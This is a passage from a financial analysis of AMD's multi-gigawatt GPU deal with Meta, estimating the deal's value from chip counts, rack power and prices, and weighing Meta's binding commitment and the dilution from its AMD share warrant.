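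The evidence does not show that anyone took the figure from Su's October remark. None of the February reports that put Meta's order above $100 billion cites the remark, and several cite the Journal instead. The Journal was also unlikely to make that mistake, because Su had told it in October that the OpenAI deal would bring in tens of billions of dollars over five years. The remark could still have made $100 billion seem plausible for an AMD deal, especially as Nvidia had announced a $100 billion investment in OpenAI only weeks earlier. But the articles would not show that kind of influence, and Wolfe's estimate shows that an analyst could reach the same total from the price per gigawatt alone.

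## What hardware a gigawatt contains

The price of a gigawatt depends first on how many GPUs it contains. Neowin did not report how many chips Wolfe Research assumed. Two other estimates give both a chip count and a price per chip, so readers can check them against what is now known about AMD's hardware.

### Two worked estimates

The calculation behind both estimates is short:

**Deal value = (total watts ÷ watts per GPU) × price per GPU + any other equipment counted**

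The part in brackets gives the number of GPUs. For this deal, the total is 6 billion watts if Meta takes the full order.

Radio Free Mobile, a technology research firm, estimated the value of AMD's deal with OpenAI, which is also for 6 gigawatts. It assumed that each GPU needs about 1,000 watts, so 6 gigawatts would power 6 million GPUs. It then assumed a price of $10,000 per GPU after a 50% discount, for a total of $60 billion. That matches Reuters' figure for the Meta deal, but nothing shows that Reuters used this estimate.

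The Next Platform's *Some More Game Theory, This Time On The AMD-Meta Platforms Deal* arrived at almost twice as much. It estimated 500,000 to 600,000 GPUs per gigawatt and used the midpoint to get 3.3 million for the full order. At an average of $35,000 each, the GPUs alone would cost $115.5 billion. The low end of the range gives $105 billion and the high end $126 billion, so the whole range supports "more than $100 billion".

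| | Radio Free Mobile (OpenAI deal) | The Next Platform (Meta deal) |
|---|---|---|
| Watts per GPU | 1,000 | About 1,820 (implied) |
| GPUs per gigawatt | 1 million | 550,000 |
| GPUs in 6 gigawatts | 6 million | 3.3 million |
| Price per GPU | $10,000 | $35,000 |
| Value per gigawatt | $10 billion | $19.25 billion |
| Value of 6 gigawatts | $60 billion | $115.5 billion |

The Next Platform divided $115.5 billion by five years to get $23.1 billion a year, then called this consistent with Su's "double digit billions per gigawatt", confusing a price per year with a price per gigawatt. The deal covers six gigawatts, so the estimate works out to $19.25 billion per gigawatt. That also fits Su's phrase, but quoting $23.1 billion as the price per gigawatt would overstate the estimate by a fifth.

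A third analyst, Matt Kimball of the research firm Moor Insights and Strategy, estimated the number of GPUs in the OpenAI order but not their price. He put it at 3.5 million to 5 million, according to Fierce Network's *AMD zeros in on data center growth with 6 GW OpenAI deal*. That implies 1,200 to about 1,700 watts per GPU, which is between the other two assumptions.

### The effect of each assumption

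The price per GPU accounts for most of the difference between the two estimates. The Next Platform's price is 3.5 times Radio Free Mobile's, while its power per GPU is only 1.8 times as high. The two differences also pull in opposite directions, because a higher price raises the total and a higher power draw lowers it. Swapping one assumption at a time shows how much they offset each other:

| | $10,000 per GPU | $35,000 per GPU |
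|---|---|---|
| 6 million GPUs | $60 billion | $210 billion |
| 3.3 million GPUs | $33 billion | $115.5 billion |

Radio Free Mobile's estimate depends more on its discount than on any other single choice. Without the discount, each GPU would cost $20,000 and all 6 million would cost $120 billion, slightly more than The Next Platform's total.

Radio Free Mobile's figure of $10,000 per chip now looks too low. Zuhair's *AMD Hikes the Price of Its Instinct MI350 AI Accelerator* cites an analyst at the bank HSBC who reported that AMD was raising the price of the MI350, an earlier chip, from $15,000 to $25,000. The $10,000 figure is a third below even the old price. Meta can expect a discount for buying in such volume, but half off the MI350's new price would still be $12,500.

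The Next Platform's $35,000 figure is 40% above HSBC's new price for the MI350, a modest increase given the improvement in hardware. StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios* reported that the standard MI455X has 50% more memory than the MI355X and four times its peak speed in the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use most.

### Chip power and rack power

Estimates of the watts per GPU differ partly because they include different equipment. The lowest figures cover only the GPU module, meaning the processor and the memory packaged with it. In a data centre, the CPUs, network cards, switches and power supplies that support the GPU also use electricity. Dividing a gigawatt by the power of the module alone therefore gives too many GPUs, unless the deal's gigawatts also cover only the modules.

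Radio Free Mobile's figure of 1,000 watts is low even for a module. AMD rates the MI355X at 1,400 watts. It has not disclosed the power of the MI455X, and its specification page for the chip also omits the price. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* reported that the chip probably uses more than 2,000 watts, based on the power of the whole rack.

The figure for a whole rack is more certain. StorageReview reported that a Helios rack draws 225 to 245 kilowatts, depending on its workload. ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* supports the upper figure, citing AMD as saying that the cooling system must remove up to 245 kilowatts of heat. Divided among the rack's 72 GPUs, that is about 3,125 to 3,400 watts each. If each GPU module uses 2,000 watts, all 72 use 144 kilowatts, and the rest of the rack uses about 80 to 100.

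At those levels, a gigawatt powers about 4,100 to 4,400 racks, or 294,000 to 320,000 GPUs. The lower figures are safer for planning because a site has to supply its racks at peak load. The next table keeps The Next Platform's price of $35,000 and changes only the power per GPU.

| Basis | Watts per GPU | GPUs per gigawatt | GPUs in 6 gigawatts | Value of 6 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Free Mobile's assumption | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 6.0 million | $210 billion |
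| MI355X module | 1,400 | 714,000 | 4.3 million | $150 billion |
| The Next Platform's midpoint | 1,820 | 550,000 | 3.3 million | $115.5 billion |
| MI455X module, at 2,000 watts | 2,000 | 500,000 | 3.0 million | $105 billion |
| Helios rack at 225 kilowatts | 3,125 | 320,000 | 1.9 million | $67 billion |
| Helios rack at 245 kilowatts | 3,400 | 294,000 | 1.8 million | $62 billion |

The last three rows use the same chip at the same price. Counting only the module's power gives $105 billion, close to the Journal's figure, while counting the whole rack's power gives $62 billion to $67 billion, close to Reuters'. This difference of about $40 billion is larger than any plausible dispute about the chip's power use would produce. There is no evidence, however, that it explains why the two news organisations' figures differ.

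The Next Platform seems to have mixed the two methods. It described the 6 gigawatts as total data-centre capacity for computing, storage and networking, so its GPU count should have been based on the power of a whole rack. But its count of 500,000 to 600,000 GPUs per gigawatt allows only 1,670 to 2,000 watts for each, about enough for the module alone. The article appeared five months before AMD launched the MI455X, so the count was a reasonable guess then, but based on the rack figures now available, it is too high by at least 180,000 GPUs per gigawatt.

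The GPU count could be lower still if the gigawatt also has to run cooling equipment outside the racks. If that equipment took a tenth of the power, for example, the rest would run 264,000 to 288,000 GPUs. At $35,000 each, they would bring in $9.3 billion to $10.1 billion per gigawatt, which hardly fits Hu's "significant double digit billions". Either AMD is charging more than $35,000 per GPU or power is not counted this way in the deal.

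Meta's custom GPU could raise or lower the number of GPUs that a gigawatt can power. StorageReview noted that customers can change the networking, CPUs and power delivery in the Helios design, so their racks may differ a good deal from AMD's. The Next Platform suggested that Meta might choose fewer processing chiplets and more memory, which could reduce the heat from each GPU. If each rack used 10% less power, a gigawatt could power about 11% more GPUs.

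Later chips will change the count again. StorageReview reported that the MI500 is due in 2027 and that AMD is already developing the MI600 for 2028. The move from the MI355X to the MI455X raised module power by at least 40%, but that need not reduce AMD's revenue per gigawatt if prices rise as fast as power. A price of $1 per watt equals $1 billion per gigawatt. An MI355X at HSBC's $25,000 costs about $17.90 per watt of module power, and an MI455X at $35,000 and 2,000 watts costs $17.50.

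### The undefined "gigawatt equivalent"

The contract presumably specifies which method applies, but AMD has not published that part. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026) describes Meta's first purchase as "one (1) gigawatt equivalent of certain AMD Instinct GPU products" without explaining the phrase or listing the products.

AMD's *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2026) does not define it either. AMD completely redacted Exhibit E, which contains the vesting schedule and describes the products that count, and Exhibit F, which covers the conditions for exercising the warrant. Terms that the warrant leaves undefined have the meanings given in the Master Purchase Agreement, which is unpublished. AMD also redacted the same two exhibits in the warrant for its earlier OpenAI deal.

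The word "equivalent" suggests that the contract converts GPUs into gigawatts by a fixed rule. Meta earns its first shares when AMD ships the first gigawatt, before anyone could measure how much electricity the installed chips use, so the companies need a way to count gigawatts at shipment, such as a set number of GPUs per gigawatt or a rated power for each model.

That rule probably uses the power of the rack rather than the module. The filing refers to a gigawatt of GPU products, which slightly favours the module, and the filings do not rule out that reading. However, a gigawatt of 2,000-watt modules would need 1.6 to 1.7 gigawatts once installed in Helios racks, and the full order would need 9 to 10 gigawatts instead of 6. This would confuse a customer planning its data centres by the gigawatt. Su also told investors that AMD and Meta were planning together which data centres would receive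 the hardware.

### What AMD could earn from a rack

If the gigawatts do refer to racks, the price of a rack is a better check than the price of a chip. AMD (2026) lists 72 GPUs, 18 EPYC CPUs and six trays of network switches in its Helios design. StorageReview identifies who makes the rack's parts. AMD makes the GPUs and CPUs, up to 216 network cards that link the rack to others, and 18 more that connect it to the rest of the data centre. Broadcom makes the 12 switch chips that join the GPUs inside the rack. The ordinary memory, storage drives, cables and cabinet come mostly from other suppliers.

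The price of $5 million to $5.5 million that Mujtaba gave for a standard rack is an industry estimate, not a list price, according to Digital Citizen's *AMD Helios AI Racks Could Cost Up to $5.5 Million*. The two articles probably repeat the same estimate, so they should not count as separate evidence. The estimate works out to $69,000 to $76,000 per GPU, including each GPU's share of the rest of the rack.

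At that price, the racks in one gigawatt would cost $20.4 billion to $24.4 billion, and those in six gigawatts $122 billion to $147 billion. These totals are an upper limit on AMD's revenue, because AMD calls Helios "a reference design, not a product for sale" and leaves the finished racks to its partners.

For the deal to be worth $60 billion, an average of $10 billion per gigawatt, AMD would have to receive between 41% and 49% of the rack price. For it to be worth more than $100 billion, AMD would have to receive at least 68% if racks are expensive and use little power, and at least 82% if they are cheaper and use more. AMD supplies most of the costly chips in a rack, including the memory packaged with each GPU, so it very likely receives more than half, but it is less certain that it receives more than two-thirds.

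This calculation also suggests that The Next Platform's $35,000 per GPU may be too low. At that price, a rack's 72 GPUs would cost $2.5 million, about half the price of the rack, leaving $2.5 million to $3 million for the CPUs, networking, assembly and the partners' profit, which seems a lot. To bring in $100 billion from GPUs alone over six gigawatts of racks, AMD would need to charge about $52,000 to $57,000 each. That is high compared with HSBC's price for the MI350, but 72 GPUs at that price would still cost less than the reported price of a Helios rack.

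The evidence suggests that AMD's revenue from the full order will be well above $60 billion and could reach $100 billion. The rack price is the weakest part of the evidence because it comes from an unnamed industry source and applies to standard racks. Meta may pay less because it is buying thousands of racks.

### From GPUs to a complete data centre

The next table starts with the GPUs, and each later row includes everything in the rows above it.

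| What the price covers | What it adds | Who receives the added money | Estimate per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | Processors and their packaged memory | AMD | $19.25 billion (The Next Platform); $10.3 billion to $11.2 billion at the same price with rack power |
| Complete racks | CPUs, network cards, switches, ordinary memory, cabinet | AMD and other suppliers | $20.4 billion to $24.4 billion, from the reported rack price and power |
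| All computing hardware | Networks between racks, and storage | Mostly other suppliers | About $35 billion (The Next Platform) |
| Complete data centre | Building, power supply and cooling | Builders and equipment makers | Higher than $35 billion on The Next Platform's figures |

The Next Platform's figure of $35 billion per gigawatt is much higher than the price of the racks, mostly because it is based on more GPUs. Spread over 550,000 GPUs, it comes to about $64,000 to buy and connect each one, slightly less than the $69,000 to $76,000 implied by the rack price. At $64,000 each, a gigawatt with 294,000 to 320,000 GPUs would cost $19 billion to $20 billion.

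The Next Platform's $35 billion estimate may also include the earlier error. If it started from $23.1 billion, which is an annual figure, instead of $19.25 billion, it is almost $4 billion too high. The Next Platform did not show how much it added for racks, networking and storage, so the starting figure is unclear.

If the hardware costs $35 billion per gigawatt, the total for the full order would be $210 billion, about twice the Journal's minimum. Both figures could be right, because most of the difference would go to companies other than AMD.

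The cost of the building, power supply and cooling depends mainly on how much electricity the site must deliver and how much heat it must remove. Meta would therefore pay roughly the same for them whether its GPUs cost $35,000 or $55,000 each, but AMD's revenue from the site would be more than 50% higher at the higher price.

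## How much of the 6 gigawatts Meta must buy

Every total for the full order assumes Meta buys all six gigawatts, but its contract obliges it to buy only one. In its Form 8-K, AMD reported that Meta had "agreed to a binding commitment" to purchase the first gigawatt of Instinct GPUs. The filing mentions the other five gigawatts only as conditions for Meta to earn AMD shares.

### What Meta signed

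Meta committed to buy one gigawatt under the Master Purchase Agreement of May 2023, which the two companies amended in February. Such agreements usually set general terms and leave quantities to later orders, so this commitment is a substantial addition.

The commitment is narrower than the package AMD announced. It covers "certain AMD Instinct GPU products", and the filing contains no similar promise for EPYC CPUs, either in the Helios racks or in Meta's ordinary servers. Purchases by Meta's affiliates and by authorised third parties count towards the commitment, so a company that assembles racks for Meta could place some of the orders.

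The press release is less clear about the quantity. AMD described a "definitive" partnership to deploy "up to 6 gigawatts" in the first bullet point and called it "a 6-gigawatt agreement" in the opening sentence. Both can be accurate, since the agreement provides for six gigawatts and AMD has disclosed nothing that would prevent Meta from buying fewer.

Where the wording differs, the 8-K is the better guide, partly because AMD filed its description of the binding commitment with the regulator but only "furnished" the press release. Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act lets investors sue over misleading statements in filed documents, but it does not cover furnished ones.

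On the February investor call, Mark Lipacis of Evercore ISI asked what "hard orders" AMD had, and whether the deal had "a take or pay element" or Meta could opt out. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for an agreed quantity even if it refuses delivery. Su replied that the agreement "goes across five years for 6 gigawatts" and that "the first gigawatt is committed", according to AMD's transcript.

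Su added that AMD had "very good near-term visibility" and, for the longer term, talked about developing the MI500 and later chips with Meta. She did not say whether Meta could opt out. Meta almost certainly did not accept take-or-pay terms for all six gigawatts, because Su would have had every reason to say so to an analyst who had just asked. Neither company has disclosed what Meta would owe if it cancelled or delayed even the first gigawatt.

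ABI Research, a technology analysis firm, described the order as one confirmed gigawatt for 2026, rising to six if performance and share-price conditions are met. It correctly separated the first gigawatt from the rest but misread the share-price condition, which affects whether Meta earns AMD shares. Meta could buy all six gigawatts at any AMD share price, and a high price would not oblige it to buy more than the first.

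### The committed part in dollars

The table below assumes that every gigawatt has the same price. The lowest price comes from AMD's guidance, and the next two are the ends of Wolfe Research's range. The highest is The Next Platform's estimate for all computing hardware, so part of that money would go to other suppliers.

| Price per gigawatt | First gigawatt (binding) | Other five (not binding) | All six |
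|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $50 billion | $60 billion |
| $15 billion | $15 billion | $75 billion | $90 billion |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $100 billion | $120 billion |
| $35 billion | $35 billion | $175 billion | $210 billion |

The binding part would be worth at least $60 billion, the lower press total, only if a single gigawatt cost that much, which is far more than any of these estimates. The Reuters and Wall Street Journal totals imply prices for the first gigawatt that differ by about $7 billion, so most of the gap between the totals comes from hardware that Meta may never order.

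### Will Meta buy the rest?

The engineering work is a good reason to expect a second gigawatt. AMD (2026), in an account of its Advancing AI 2026 event, described engineers from both companies testing Helios side by side and said the collaboration was already informing the MI500. Meta would gain little from shaping that chip if it meant to stop buying at the MI450. The companies are also deciding on power and cooling early, and a data centre that Meta designs around Helios racks would be awkward to fill with other hardware.

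Meta is also unlikely to stop at one gigawatt for lack of money. In October it announced plans to sell up to $95 billion of stock to pay for AI infrastructure (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares*). Investors asked for about five times the common shares on offer, according to Dina. Meta has not reserved any of the proceeds for AMD.

The warrant gives Meta another reason to keep buying, because Meta earns all 160 million shares only if it buys all six gigawatts. The warrant expires in February 2031, so Meta would need to buy about 1.3 gigawatts a year from the second half of 2026 to reach six in time.

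However, Meta uses several suppliers alongside its own MTIA chips, a policy it called a "portfolio approach". This helps AMD win orders from a company that would otherwise depend on Nvidia, but it also gives Meta a reason to limit how much it buys from AMD. On the day in October that AMD announced its $1 billion investment in Meta, Nvidia announced a $3 billion investment in the company. Deutscher reported that, as part of the Nvidia deal, Meta plans to use more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs and to buy more of its networking equipment.

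The custom GPU ties the companies together less tightly than it might seem. Su told Antoine Chkaiban of New Street Research that at least 95% of the software work would carry over to AMD's other customers. AMD would lose little of that work if Meta stopped buying, which may have made it easier for AMD to accept a commitment to only one gigawatt. The Helios rack also follows an open standard that Meta introduced, so other suppliers could build equipment to fit Meta's sites.

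Meta has a much stronger reason to buy the second gigawatt than the sixth. The last gigawatts would probably use chips that AMD has not finished designing, and those chips would have to compete with future products from Nvidia and Meta itself.

An investor who counts all six gigawatts in full is assuming that Meta is certain to buy another after each of the first five. Suppose, as an illustration, that the chance is 80% each time. The expected purchase is then 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁵, or about 3.7 gigawatts, and the chance that Meta buys all six is 33%. At $15 billion per gigawatt, the expected revenue is about $55 billion, compared with $90 billion for the full order. If the chance is 90% each time, the expected purchase rises to 4.7 gigawatts and the expected revenue to $70 billion.

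### Deliveries by December 2026

AMD (2026) reported in its second-quarter filing that shipments were due to begin in the second half of the year and that Meta had not earned any shares by 27 June. This was expected, since the first shares require shipment of the whole first gigawatt.

AMD started shipping the standard MI455X in volume in the third quarter. Kovar (2026) reports in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that five lead customers (Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle) brought their first Helios racks online. Meta was still testing its racks in late October.

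Those first racks are probably a very small part of the order. AMD has not said how many there are, but a gigawatt needs more than 4,000, so even 100 racks would be about 2% of the commitment. They may not contain Meta's custom GPU, because according to Dina's account of the October announcement, Meta will deploy that chip in the future. Whether racks with the standard chip count towards the binding gigawatt depends on a product list that AMD has not published.

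AMD's quarterly results also suggest that large deliveries had barely begun. The first-half figures in the table come from AMD's second-quarter filing. The third-quarter results and the forecast come from a Korean news report, *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* (박, 2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Total revenue | Data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First | $10.25 billion | $5.78 billion |
| Second | $11.54 billion | $6.72 billion |
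| Third | $13.38 billion | $8.55 billion |
| Fourth (forecast) | $17 billion, plus or minus 3% | No separate forecast |

AMD attributed its first-half data-centre growth mainly to EPYC CPUs and the older MI350 GPUs. Su expects Helios deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter, when Dell, HPE and other partners begin shipping systems. The forecast seems credible, since third-quarter revenue was slightly above the top of the range AMD gave in August.

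At the midpoint of the forecast, fourth-quarter revenue would be $3.6 billion higher than third-quarter revenue. If all of that increase came from Helios hardware at AMD's minimum of $10 billion per gigawatt, that would be a little over a third of a gigawatt, shared among at least five customers. The amount could be larger if Helios is replacing sales of older GPUs, or smaller if new CPUs account for much of the growth. Even so, Meta will almost certainly not have received its full committed gigawatt by the end of 2026.

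### A check from the 2027 forecast

Deliveries should be much larger in 2027. On the third-quarter call, an analyst asked about the roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD deployments planned for that year. According to Kovar, Su answered that AMD and its customers had good visibility into the land and power for 2027. She did not dispute the quantity.

That quantity allows a rough check of the price per gigawatt against AMD's revenue forecast. According to 박, Su expects total revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, with data-centre chips bringing in about 80% of the total. If AMD meets its fourth-quarter forecast, its 2026 revenue will be about $52 billion. Growth of 80% would raise that to $94 billion, including about $75 billion from data centres. Dividing the data-centre revenue by 3 gigawatts gives $25 billion per gigawatt.

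That is too high for GPU hardware alone, because the $75 billion also includes server CPUs. AMD expects its server revenue to double in 2027 (Wheatley, 2026, *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*). If CPUs made up 40% of data-centre revenue, for example, the remaining $45 billion would be $15 billion per gigawatt, the bottom of Wolfe's range. The result would be higher if revenue grew by much more than 80%, and it assumes that AMD gets paid for the same 3 gigawatts that customers install that year.

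The check gives only an average for all of AMD's customers. Meta could be paying less because of the size of its order, or more because of its custom chip. The 3-gigawatt plan also doesn't show how much of the hardware will go to Meta.

### Why the accounts do not show Meta's order

Because AMD's data-centre revenue includes CPUs as well as GPUs, a record quarter could come from Meta, from OpenAI or from cloud companies buying ordinary servers. Even a breakdown by customer might not show how much Meta bought, because AMD may record some sales for Meta's data centres as sales to the partners that build the racks.

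The binding gigawatt also doesn't appear in AMD's reported "remaining performance obligations", meaning revenue from signed contracts for work it has not yet completed. At the end of June, AMD reported only $222 million of these under contracts with an original expected duration of more than a year. Meta's first gigawatt should be worth at least $10 billion, about 45 times as much.

Investors cannot use this small figure to check the value of the deal. AMD leaves out contracts expected to last a year or less, and it probably treats each of Meta's purchase orders as a separate short contract under the master agreement. The figure could therefore be small even if Meta's commitment is real.

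AMD's own purchase commitments are also concentrated in the near term. At the end of June it had about $30.3 billion of unconditional commitments, mostly for chip manufacturing, components and cloud computing capacity, with $17.4 billion due in the rest of 2026 and only $5.5 billion in 2027. These amounts cover all of AMD's products, and Su has since said that AMD secured more supply for 2027. Still, AMD appears not to have placed firm orders by the end of June for most of the hardware in Meta's later gigawatts.

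Meta's quarterly filings have a similar limitation. Companies generally report their non-cancellable purchases as one total for many suppliers, and Meta's total would include at most the first AMD gigawatt, since Meta is free not to buy the others. A jump in the total in early 2026 would not be enough to work out the price of that gigawatt, because Meta's large Nvidia order came a week before the AMD deal and both would enter its accounts in the same quarter.

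## What the AMD shares do to the price

AMD may give Meta up to 160 million shares for almost nothing, so even a published invoice would overstate what the hardware costs Meta. According to Scott (2026), the shares would be worth about $72.6 billion at AMD's late-November price, more than the $60 billion Reuters reported for the whole deal. Neither press total subtracts the value of the shares.

### The conditions on the warrant

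Meta earns the one-cent shares in stages. Each stage vests when Meta's GPU purchases and AMD's share price have both reached set levels. According to AMD's 8-K, the purchase levels run from one gigawatt to six, and the share-price levels rise to $600.

Meta can exercise a vested stage of the warrant only if it also meets "certain other technical and commercial conditions", and the warrant expires in February 2031. AMD redacted the details of the stages, so an outsider can value the whole warrant but not its parts. If every gigawatt earned the same number of shares, the first would bring Meta about 27 million, worth $12.1 billion at the late-November price. That is more than AMD's minimum of $10 billion for the hardware itself, but AMD may have made the first stage much smaller.

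Meta can sell the shares once it has them, subject to securities law and some limits that the 8-K does not list, so the market price is a fair measure of their value to Meta. However, selling 160 million shares quickly would probably push the price down. Meta needs AMD's consent to transfer the warrant itself to another company, unless Meta controls that company.

### Share price and vesting by December 2026

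Meta had earned no shares by 26 September, the end of AMD's third quarter, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). It has very likely earned none since, because deliveries of the first gigawatt had barely begun.

AMD's share price has risen much faster than its deliveries to Meta. The shares closed at $196.60 on the day before the announcement and later traded above $600, as Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares* reported, before falling back. EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026) gives closing prices of $504.80 on 30 October and $466.84 on 2 November, and Scott's valuation implies about $454 in late November. On 30 October alone, a fall of almost 11% cut the value of Meta's potential shares by nearly $10 billion, which is as much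 as AMD's minimum price for a gigawatt of hardware.

Meta must still meet the purchase conditions to receive the shares, even though AMD's share price crossed $600. That crossing may have satisfied the final price threshold, but this is unclear from the public documents. The contract could require the share price to reach $600 once, to stay there for a period, or to be there when Meta completes its purchases. In the last case, the price would have to rise 32% from its late-November level.

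### The net price

The net price is what Meta pays for the hardware minus the value of the AMD shares it receives. The table shows the net price if Meta buys all six gigawatts and earns every share, calculated from the two press totals and from $120 billion, the top of Wolfe Research's range.

| AMD share price | Value of 160 million shares | Net price if Meta pays $60 billion | Net price if Meta pays $100 billion | Net price if Meta pays $120 billion |
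|---|---|---|---|---|
| $196.60 (23 February 2026) | $31.5 billion | $28.5 billion | $68.5 billion | $88.5 billion |
| About $454 (late November 2026) | $72.6 billion | −$12.6 billion | $27.4 billion | $47.4 billion |
| $600 (final threshold) | $96 billion | −$36 billion | $4 billion | $24 billion |

At the February share price, the warrant reduces a $60 billion bill by 52% and a $120 billion bill by 26%. Meta would pay a net $4.75 billion or $14.75 billion per gigawatt.

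AMD promised a fixed number of shares rather than a fixed dollar amount, so the shares are worth more than $60 billion whenever AMD trades above $375. If AMD's share price triples, their value triples too, but the bill for the chips does not. A cash rebate of $31.5 billion would have kept the net price the same regardless of AMD's share price.

If the net price were negative, AMD would still collect $60 billion in cash for its chips. Meta would come out ahead because investors had tripled their valuation of AMD as a whole, including its CPUs and its sales to other customers.

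A valuation of the deal as signed should subtract at most $31.5 billion for the AMD shares. A conditional right to receive a share in the future cannot be worth more than the share is worth today, at least when the company pays no dividend, and AMD pays none. The warrant was probably worth much less than that in February, since Meta might stop buying early or AMD's share price might never reach the later thresholds. The $96 billion figure is a poor measure of the discount Meta negotiated because it assumes that everything goes well for both companies.

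### Who bears the cost

AMD will issue new shares to Meta, so its existing shareholders bear the cost because each will own a smaller part of the company. AMD had 1.63 billion shares outstanding in late April, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter. Another 160 million would give Meta 8.9% of the enlarged company, and an investor who owned 1% before would own 0.91% afterwards. OpenAI holds a matching warrant, and International Business Times puts the two customers' combined stake at about 16% if both earn all their shares.

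AMD bears this cost only if Meta's purchases and AMD's share price both rise. If Meta buys all six gigawatts but the share price stays below the later thresholds, Meta doesn't get the shares tied to those thresholds. If the share price soars but Meta stops after one gigawatt, it gets at most the first stage of shares. An ordinary discount would have cost AMD money in both cases.

By the time AMD's shareholders gave up the full amount, the rise from $196.60 to $600 would have added about $658 billion to the value of their existing shares, nearly seven times what Meta's shares would be worth. Meta would have caused only part of that gain. AMD's share price more than doubled in 2026 before Meta had received its first gigawatt, helped by strong demand for server CPUs. The price thresholds therefore reward Meta partly for AMD's success with other customers.

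### Vivek Arya's "even swap"

Vivek Arya of Bank of America challenged Su on the cost during the February call. He compared the estimate of $30 billion to $35 billion in net income with the roughly $30 billion of stock that AMD was giving away, and said "it seems like an even swap". He asked why AMD needed to give up 10% of its equity if the product was so good.

Su replied that the deal was "very accretive" to earnings, meaning it would raise earnings per share even after AMD counts the new shares. She also asked investors to look beyond the deal's economics, because working closely with Meta would improve AMD's software and future chips. She did not think every MI450 customer was of Meta's "size and scale".

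Arya and Su could both be right, because they were measuring different things. Spread over five years, Arya's estimate comes to $6 billion to $7 billion of extra income a year. AMD's adjusted net income in 2025 was $6.8 billion. The deal would therefore roughly double the 2025 profit while adding just under 10% to the number of shares, so earnings per share would rise by about 70% to 85%, which is certainly accretive. But the deal could still be a poor bargain if AMD could have won the same sales for fewer shares.

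Timothy Arcuri of UBS then asked whether Meta would have bought without the warrant. Su did not answer directly. She said that AMD and the MI450 would have done well without the agreement, but that AMD wanted something "transformational". Her answer is not very reassuring for shareholders, because the more Meta would have bought anyway, the less AMD got for its stock. Bob O'Donnell of Technalysis Research made a similar judgement in November, telling Reuters that the incentives probably mattered for some of the sales but that unmet demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more (Colliander, 2026, *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*).

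By a rough calculation, the warrant will lower AMD's earnings per share unless at least half of Meta's order is business AMD would not have won without it. On the February call, Hu repeated AMD's target of more than $20 in annual earnings per share within three to five years. Suppose AMD would earn $20 a share, or about $33 billion a year, without any sales that depend on the warrant. The warrant would then have to add $3.2 billion a year in profit to keep earnings per share from falling. On Arya's estimate, that is about half the profit from Meta's order.

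### The sales behind Arya's estimate

Arya's income estimate is also some evidence of which headline value is closer, though the answer depends on the profit margin. The first two rows of the table use AMD's own adjusted results. The second-quarter margin is based on net income of $2.8 billion on revenue of $11.5 billion.

| Net income as a share of sales | Basis | Sales if income is $30 billion | Sales if income is $35 billion |
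|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | AMD's 2025 results | $150 billion | $175 billion |
| 24% | AMD's second quarter of 2026 | $125 billion | $146 billion |
| 30% | Illustration | $100 billion | $117 billion |
| 43.5% | 50% gross margin, no other cost except 13% tax | $69 billion | $80 billion |

None of these margins gives $60 billion. To earn $30 billion to $35 billion on sales of $60 billion, AMD would have to keep 50% to 58% of that revenue as profit after tax, or 57% to 67% before tax. Its gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of making the products but before research and other expenses, was 56% in the third quarter, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). For both the sales and profit figures to be true, AI GPUs would have to be far more profitable than AMD's average product.

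The estimate fits the Wall Street Journal's "more than $100 billion" if AMD keeps up to about a third of the sales as net income. That seems reasonable, since the order should add little to AMD's operating costs. The totals in the last row are possible only if the order adds no operating costs.

This supports the higher figure but does not prove it. Arya did not say on the call how the estimate worked, and analysts usually start from an assumed price per gigawatt. If Arya did so, the calculation above mostly reproduces that assumption.

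### How the shares enter AMD's accounts

American accounting rules normally treat shares that a company gives a customer as a discount. The company deducts the shares' value from the revenue it reports on its sales to that customer, unless the customer provides a separate product or service in return. It generally uses the value on the day it granted the shares and spreads the deduction over the purchases that earn them.

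At the February share price, the deduction for the Meta deal could be as much as $31.5 billion, or about $5.2 billion per gigawatt. If Meta paid $15 billion for a gigawatt, AMD might report only $9.8 billion of revenue. Hu did not say whether her "significant double digit billions" per gigawatt was before or after any deduction. If it was after, Meta would pay more than her guidance suggests.

In the one paragraph on the warrants in its first-quarter filing, AMD says they had no effect on its accounts because no shares had vested. It will treat them as a liability until they meet certain conditions for counting as equity. Unlike with ordinary equity, a company has to keep revaluing a liability of this kind, and each change in value raises or lowers its profit. AMD gives no dollar value for either warrant in the filing.

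The first effect on earnings came in the third quarter, when AMD recorded a non-cash charge of $1.1 billion for the Meta and OpenAI warrants together. International Business Times put the market value of the shares under both warrants at about $155 billion that week. The charge is less than 1% of that, much too small to be AMD's estimate of what the shares will eventually cost.

Colliander reported that AMD revalues the warrants every quarter and that the result depends mainly on AMD's share price. A rise in the share price therefore reduces AMD's reported profit. Each $10 rise adds $1.6 billion to the market value of Meta's full allotment, though AMD may recognise only part of that increase at once.

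The charge was one reason AMD reported earnings of $1.46 a share under standard accounting rules but $2.09 on its adjusted measure, which excludes the revaluation. 东方财富网 noted that the charge did not affect free cash flow. Excluding a quarterly change in value is defensible because no money leaves the company. But the adjusted figure makes the deal look cheaper than it is until AMD issues the shares, which will then reduce adjusted earnings per share too.

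On the November results call, Hu told analysts to expect larger revaluations in future quarters, according to Colliander. She said dilution will begin only once the customers have met the delivery and commercial conditions, and that AMD expects to say more about the timing in 2027.

### AMD's $1 billion investment in Meta

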